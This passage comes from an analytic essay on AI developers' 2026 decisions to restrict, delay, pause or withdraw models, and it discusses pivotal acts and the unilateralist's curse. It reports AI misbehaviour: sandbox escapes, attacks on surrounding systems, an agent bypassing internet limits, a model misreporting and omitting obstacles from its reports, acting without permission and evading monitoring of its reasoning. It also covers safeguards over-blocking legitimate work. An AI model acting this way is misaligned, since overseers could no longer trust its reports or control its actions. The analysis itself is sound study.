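In April 2026 Anthropic faced a real decision much like the laboratory's. It had built Claude Mythos Preview, the very capable hacking model that Jack Clark said other companies would soon match. Anthropic feared that attackers would use such a model to find and exploit flaws in software that millions of people depend on, so it restricted the model to selected partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start.

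Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners using the model had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the start of June. This supports the fear of criminal misuse, since a criminal with the same model could presumably have found many of the same flaws. It does not show how many criminals would have tried, or how many of the flaws they could have found with other tools.

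The availability of other tools seems to matter a good deal. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of a security firm's tests, in which one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found had been missed by all the other leading models tested. At least one other model presumably found each of the rest. If that is typical, Mythos mostly adds speed and convenience, for attackers and defenders alike. But this is one unnamed firm's experience, and the bugs that only Mythos finds may include the most valuable ones.

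On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It said a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it released a model of the same class to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reports that guardrails barred the model's use in risky areas such as cybersecurity.

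The two statements seem inconsistent but can plausibly be reconciled. In June Anthropic was looking for safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. A safeguard that blocks most cybersecurity requests doesn't need that precision. Anthropic called the public version Fable and reserved the less restricted versions, sold as Mythos, for organisations it had vetted. The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic was not alone in deciding who could use them.

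By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Help Net Security reports that the public version blocks requests such as simulated attacks on a network and most biology research, and passes them to an older model to answer. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. In more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

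Anthropic had also forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced a model with comparable abilities after three months, and released it with safeguards. This first rival arrived sooner than Anthropic's range implied, but the forecast was about many companies and runs until June 2027, so it can only be partly scored so far.

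Nobody can tell how many attacks the restriction prevented, because there was no unrestricted release for comparison. But the limited stage did reveal a problem by June, when Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. The laboratory in the example missed the same problem when it forgot to call a maintainer.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this could lead to severe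 harm if criminals misuse the model or if the model itself takes unauthorised actions.

The evidence for the capability was stronger than a single benchmark score. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that had not been public. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

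OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to check requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

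OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it instead of solving the task it was given, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI had strong reason to correct this particular fault, so the result is weaker evidence about different situations, such as the AI Security Institute's simulations, in which Astra did worse than earlier models.

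OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning as it works, and can stop an unauthorised action. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. On one safety test, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent. The model therefore seemed to misbehave less often, but monitoring its reasoning may have become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour.

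Astra went on sale two days after the announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". A few days is too short to learn much from the first group, so this was closer to a broad launch than to a staged release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. The lasting restriction was on the most advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI gave to a small group of testers before extending them to more defenders.

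### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the new model wrote better, managed complex jobs alone and gave up less easily, but that it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also occasionally continued without asking, even using outside tools when that could be risky.

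The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes some tests in which the model did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the decision a trade-off. She explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) that the model had become more persistent, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence and unauthorised behaviour are closely connected, because an agent that keeps looking for ways round an obstacle will sometimes find one that its user would have forbidden.

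The case for waiting was unusually clear here because OpenAI had already seen the model misbehave, whereas the predictions about Mythos Preview and Astra required guessing what criminals would do. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were never on sale, so withholding a model from the public protects people only if the developer also controls its own use of it.

OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), about seven weeks after the announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety findings. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

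The first of these faults resembles one that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. OpenAI might reasonably consider omitting an obstacle less serious than misreporting an action, but the episode still shows why "about as good as the last model" is a risky standard. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean a developer is losing ground, because each new model takes on harder work and becomes better at recognising tests. Before seeing the results, a developer could guard against this by setting an absolute limit on how often a model may misreport its actions.

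Axios interviewed more than two dozen people and reported on 24 November that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models might never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of that report, says the options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories. Anthropic pointed out that this would not eliminate the risks.

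Six days later, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one. Dario Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays". He said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to any incident. That delay is closer to the Rio version of precaution than the shelving of GPT-6.1, which was a response to faults OpenAI had already seen.

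### Critics of the warnings

Some critics think these companies exaggerate the danger. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the restricted launch with that of GPT-2, which OpenAI also withheld while publicising its fears. A reputation for building dangerously powerful systems can attract investors and customers.

The comparison is fair about the publicity but less so about the evidence. For GPT-2, OpenAI had little more than a list of possible misuses, whereas by June 2026 Anthropic's partners had evidence of thousands of actual software flaws, and outsiders could check some of them once the software's makers fixed them. In both cases, the developers knew far more about what the model could do than about who would misuse it and how soon.

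In the Tom's Hardware article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power, accepts that many people in the companies sincerely believe their warnings. But he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums while cheaper rivals catch up, so they would benefit from rules that hold those rivals back. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones.

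A commercial motive is a good reason to check a warning, but it can't show that the warning is false. Commercial motives can also conflict, since a company may profit from a frightening announcement and still lose money when it delays the product. OpenAI gave up at least some revenue by holding back GPT-6.1, and Anthropic paused releases within two weeks of going public, when it was under pressure to please investors. These decisions are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, although a company might also accept a short delay to avoid an expensive scandal. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that people have accused the company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

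Other critics think the limits are too weak. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's precautions for GPT-6.2 would be sufficient "if it mattered most". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, again written as thezvi, he calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He also argues that by racing to build powerful models so that it can set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race. A developer that shares his view would set the possible harm in the laboratory's calculation much higher than 1,000, and would find a limited stage worth attempting only if it was almost certain to reveal the danger. If the harm were 10,000 units and 5 per cent of it still fell in the limited stage, even a stage that never missed the danger would be worth 0.9 × 55 − 0.1 × 500, or −0.5.

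In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The people who would bear most of the harm have no say, and a company with less money or a more determined rival might have decided differently given the same test results.

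Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and regulators who could block a model's release, or even its internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Developers would no longer be free to judge their own models, but the uncertainty would remain because regulators would have to rely on much the same tests. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public can usually identify the victims of a bad release more easily than the people a delayed release would have helped.

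### The harms of withholding

If a developer can foresee that criminals will misuse a tool, it can also foresee that people without the tool will suffer attacks they might have prevented with it. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it, which is about one in a thousand if 200,000 needed such a model.

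The selection was defensible, because Anthropic chose partners whose software many others use. When a browser's maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. But a small hospital may run old or custom software that no large partner will ever examine. Nobody at the hospital consented to the restriction, and most of its staff will not know it exists.

Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, and that Amodei thinks this scale is representative of what AI is finding across the industry. If he is right, organisations without such tools probably have many serious flaws they don't know about. They will be most exposed if criminals obtain a comparable model before these organisations do, and how soon that could happen is uncertain. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are four months behind, while Amodei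 thinks Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A nine-month repair programme would finish in time on some of these estimates but not on others.

A head start is also temporary. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in Firefox during 2026. Yet Mythos 5.2 found about twice as many as Mythos 5.1 had in a comparable search. Each more capable model may therefore find flaws that the last one missed, and defenders who were left out before will again need access.

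OpenAI tried a different compromise in April. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, it expanded a programme that checks people's identities and gives more powerful features to those who pass stricter checks. It intended to give thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. This reaches far more people than a list of chosen partners can, including some who work alone, but it also gives a patient criminal more chances to pose as a defender. Whether that risk is acceptable depends partly on how much the model adds to tools already on the market, and different models may justify different degrees of access.

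Safeguards can stop people from using a model for legitimate work even when they have access to it. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would create more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and would sometimes stop legitimate defensive work or long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic reported that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that its safeguards are just as robust as before. If so, most of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless.

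The laboratory could easily count these losses twice. Its 60 units of benefit already include the break-ins that defenders would prevent with the model, so it should not count them again as a harm of withholding the model. But it has to estimate the benefit as carefully as the harm. If the benefit were 120 units instead of 60, releasing at once would be worth +8 instead of −46. A laboratory could easily make an error of that size if it asked ten experts how criminals would use the model but asked nobody how hospitals would use it.

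Wider access doesn't help every defender. Releasing the model without paying anyone to fix the flaws it finds may harm the overloaded volunteers who maintain open-source software more than withholding it would. In June, Anthropic said it was discussing with others how to review and patch more open-source software, and that it wanted to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

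## Disruptive actions taken by one developer

A disruptive action is a step by which one developer tries to change the situation for everyone, including rivals and governments. One example is halting training in the hope that others will halt too. The purpose of such an action is to make others react, whereas a company that sells access to a model mainly wants customers, and its rivals' reactions are a side effect. The success of a disruptive action therefore depends on how others react, which developers usually find harder to predict than what their own models can do.

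### Pivotal acts

The most extreme proposal is the "pivotal act", in which one group uses advanced AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The title refers to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

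1. An AI far more capable than people could kill everyone if its goals differed from those its makers intended.
2. Building a safe one does not remove the danger, because several other groups will be able to build an unsafe one within about two years.
3. Agreements and laws will not stop all of them in time, because the chips are everywhere and the knowledge keeps spreading.
4. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop them.
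5. So the first group with a powerful enough AI must use it to stop the others while it still can.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that destroys the world's advanced chips to illustrate the scale of the task, not to propose a plan. Such an AI would have to be dangerous by design. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* compares it to a nuclear reactor, which needs working safety mechanisms to prevent a meltdown.

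The second premise has held up fairly well. OpenAI announced hacking abilities comparable to those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within five months. The third premise is weaker, because the incident hotline that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is some evidence that rival governments can cooperate on AI, though it falls far short of an enforceable limit.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), two months before Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that having such a plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. Rivals who suspect that a laboratory plans to disable them have reason to distrust it, keep their safety research to themselves and speed up their own work. The laboratory's own staff may also come to fear what their colleagues will do with the system.

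Critch also rejected the inference that because somebody must stop unsafe projects, one company must do it alone. That inference treats past failures of regulation as proof that regulation will keep failing, even once an AI exists that could show officials how serious the danger is. An AI capable of a pivotal act could presumably also help governments enforce limits on hardware. His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests changing humanity's course through many acts by many people and institutions. Critch concedes that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practicable and involve less extreme risks.

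Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that inaction has foreseeable effects too. If a laboratory expects a reckless rival within two years and could stop it but doesn't, any disaster the rival causes is a foreseen result of the laboratory's restraint. That is correct, but it means only that the laboratory has to compare acting with not acting.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 30 per cent if nobody attempts a pivotal act. A successful attempt lowers it to 5 per cent. A failed one, in which the AI misbehaves or a government retaliates, raises it to 60 per cent. If s is the chance of success, the risk after an attempt, in per cent, is

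5s + 60(1 − s) = 60 − 55s,

which is below 30 only if s is above about 55 per cent.

Critch's point about intentions complicates the comparison. Suppose s is 50 per cent, so that an attempt would leave a risk of 32.5 per cent and the laboratory ought to hold back. Rivals then hear of the plan and hurry, which raises the risk if no attempt is made to 40 per cent. If an attempt would still leave a risk of 32.5 per cent, it now looks justified, although everyone would have been safer if nobody had made the plan. A laboratory that looked only at the final comparison would not notice that its own plan had raised the risk.

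### The unilateralist's curse

Good motives do not prevent this kind of mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, working paper 2013, journal version 2016) describes several agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each relies on its own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

Suppose five developers are considering a step that would be harmful, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten developers it would be about 65 per cent. Commercial motives would probably raise these chances, because a company that profits from a step is more likely to judge it beneficial.

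*Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, the "winner's curse". The winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse by considering why nobody else has acted. Suppose that a step is equally likely beforehand to be beneficial or harmful, and that each of five developers independently judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time. If one favours it and four do not, the odds that it is beneficial are 0.9 × 0.1⁴ to 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 1 to 729. A developer that alone favours a step should therefore need a strong reason to think it has information the others lack.

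Real developers' judgments are correlated, because they read the same research, hire from the same pool and use similar tests. If all five always agreed, the chance of a mistaken step would fall from 41 to 10 per cent. If they all agreed in half of cases and judged independently in the rest, it would be about 26 per cent. But correlation also makes agreement less reassuring, because four developers who repeat the same mistake add no evidence. A flaw in a test that everyone uses could raise every developer's error rate.

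The unilateralist's curse can also lead to too little action, when any single party can block a beneficial step. Suppose a pause would be beneficial but works only if all five developers join, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as harmful. There is then a 41 per cent chance that at least one refuses and the pause fails.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. Developers could share their evidence before anyone acts, or each could discount its own judgment, as the auction winner should. They could also defer to a vote, a regulator or another accepted procedure, even when they are confident that the result is wrong. If the five developers voted on the harmful step, it would go ahead only if at least three were mistaken, which has a less than 1 per cent chance of happening. A vote would not help if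 they all made the same error.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support the principle of conformity, as even its proposers concede. Inventors and dissidents have often been right to ignore the majority. This is a good objection to requiring conformity everywhere, but most of those people could have been wrong without endangering everyone else. The case for conformity is much stronger when one mistake would affect the whole world and nobody could undo it.

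### One-sided pauses

Stopping training is a much milder step, which OpenAI and Anthropic both took in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes its August pause, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its own. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers OpenAI's wider September pause, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's later delay.

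| Developer and date | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during evaluations |
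| OpenAI, by 25 September | All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | An agent in training had got past internet restrictions |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The start of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

The August and September pauses were barely disruptive, because the companies were mainly repairing their own safeguards. Anthropic announced its pause 13 days after OpenAI did, but it had its own incidents to deal with, so the timing may not show that pauses spread.

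The direct effects of a pause are easy to foresee, since staff have more time for security and the next model arrives later. The effect on rivals is much harder to predict. If a competitor is four months behind and does not slow down, a leader that completely halts development for six weeks loses about a third of its lead. Whether that makes the world safer depends on who the competitor is and what the leader does with the six weeks.

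The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2026 against what he called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). SURA holds that companies that fear they are building something catastrophic should stop even if nobody else does, and that their worried employees should resign. According to Mowshowitz in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he wants companies that take the danger seriously to be among those building the most powerful systems. Mowshowitz replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that resigning publicly clearly works.

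Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticizes Alexander's fallback plan, in which the careful companies accelerate, use their lead to improve safety, and release at the last possible moment. He thinks it is equivalent to cruder calls for American dominance, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore be first. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since nearly every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one, and the one with the most flattering view of itself has the most reason to accelerate.

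*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that ends if other developers do not follow. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. This limits the loss if the company is wrong about its rivals. Suppose a general pause is worth 50 units, and a company whose rivals ignore its pause loses 5 units if it resumes promptly but 40 if it stops for good. If p is the chance that rivals follow, the conditional pause is worth trying when 50p is greater than 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 9 per cent. The unconditional pause is worth trying only when p is above about 44 per cent.

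Making a pause conditional on others following creates problems. Irving warns that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether others had really responded, which companies rarely do. A rival that knows the pause will end if nobody follows can also wait it out. So the condition makes the developer's loss easier to foresee, but may reduce the chance that the pause achieves anything.

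### Amodei's call to pace development

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole AI industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which he thought showed what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that researchers now had plenty to study.

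His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this step lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down. The second step would require the American government to exempt competitors from antitrust law so they could agree on limits.

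Reactions to the proposal were mixed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and that OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance.

China's hostility was the easiest of these reactions to predict. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A government is unlikely to welcome a request to slow down from people who are trying to cut off its supplies. OpenAI's promise is the best evidence that Amodei influenced a rival, because it came quickly and matched his first step. But Mowshowitz says the companies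 have since given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Many critics focused on Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's earlier suggestion of a temporary slowdown, in June, had drawn similar complaints. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said the company was promoting an option it did not plan to take and called this "cost-free" rhetoric. His prediction now looks partly wrong, because Anthropic did delay training in November, but the company has never accepted a general pause. In his second essay, Amodei still calls one "infeasible and undesirable". He also admits that leading the field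 gives Anthropic more influence over safety but speeds up everyone else.

In the second essay, Anthropic newly commits to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of models lead to disaster, the 14-day waits would postpone it by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

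Even 84 days is generous, as Häggström recognises, because it assumes that nothing happens during the wait. Researchers can continue with the older model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of T days delays the next generation by about

T × (1 − 1/s)

days. A new model that doubled the speed of research would make a 14-day wait worth 7 days, or 42 over six generations. If it made research only 20 per cent faster, the wait would be worth a little over 2 days. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it, so a doubling from one generation to the next would be a very large jump. With that same doubling, a 90-day wait would add 45 days each time.

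The waiting period has a purpose besides delay. Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and staff could use the time to look for faults. This benefit is easier to foresee than any effect on rivals, because it depends mostly on what Anthropic does in those two weeks.

### Withdrawing a model people rely on

Removing a capability can also harm people who rely on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, mainly so that users wouldn't have to choose from a long menu of models. Many users complained that they had lost a model they used for creative work or had come to treat as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, and Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

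In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. But 0.1 per cent of 800 million users would be 800,000 people. Those who still chose an old model were likely to be the most attached to it, so an average over all users would have hidden nearly all of the harm.

OpenAI could have foreseen how users would react to the first withdrawal of GPT-4o, because its researchers had been studying emotional reliance on chatbots before the launch. It did foresee the reaction to the second withdrawal, and gave about two weeks' notice. Users' loss also has to be weighed against the harm of keeping the model available. Several lawsuits over suicide and delusions involved GPT-4o, so withdrawing it may have protected some users while distressing others, and may have done both to some.

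Claude Fable 5 became unavailable because of the US government's export control directive, not because Anthropic chose to withdraw it. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) mentions the suspension, which came within weeks of Fable's release in June. Export controls usually concern who abroad may obtain a technology, so the government was presumably worried partly about foreign access, but suspending all access affected American customers too. By September the public could use a successor, Fable 5.1.

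Anthropic had reason to expect some official reaction, because it had itself warned in June about missing safeguards. The government's use of export law and the speed of its action would have been much harder to predict. Customers had even less warning. A developer can foresee that a hospital whose software depends on its model needs a fallback in case the model is switched off, even without knowing whether the developer, a court or a government will do it.

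### Precedent, opponents and reversibility

The second withdrawal of GPT-4o was easier to predict than the first because OpenAI had made nearly the same decision six months earlier. Developers have much less experience with one-sided pauses and none with pivotal acts, and comparisons can mislead when there is no close precedent. Infobae reports that Amodei likened a speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Those treaties show that rivals can accept limits, but they were agreements between governments that could count each other's launchers from satellites. They provide little evidence of how other companies would respond if one stopped.

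Opponents make prediction even harder because they respond to what they think the developer will do next. Customers who lose a chatbot seldom hide their plans, but a rival may praise a pause in public while training faster in private. The developer can try to keep its own plans secret, but it then loses the main protection against the unilateralist's curse, because nobody outside can examine its evidence or point out a mistake. This conflict would be most severe for a pivotal act, since a group that announced one could expect its targets to prepare.

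A developer that cannot reverse an action has to predict later effects that it could otherwise have observed and then corrected. The action's immediate effects are no harder to foresee. Anthropic can resume training in January, although it may not recover the lead it gave up. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of realising that it had misjudged its users. Replacing the world's advanced chips would take much longer, and governments would react to their destruction long before the chips were replaced.
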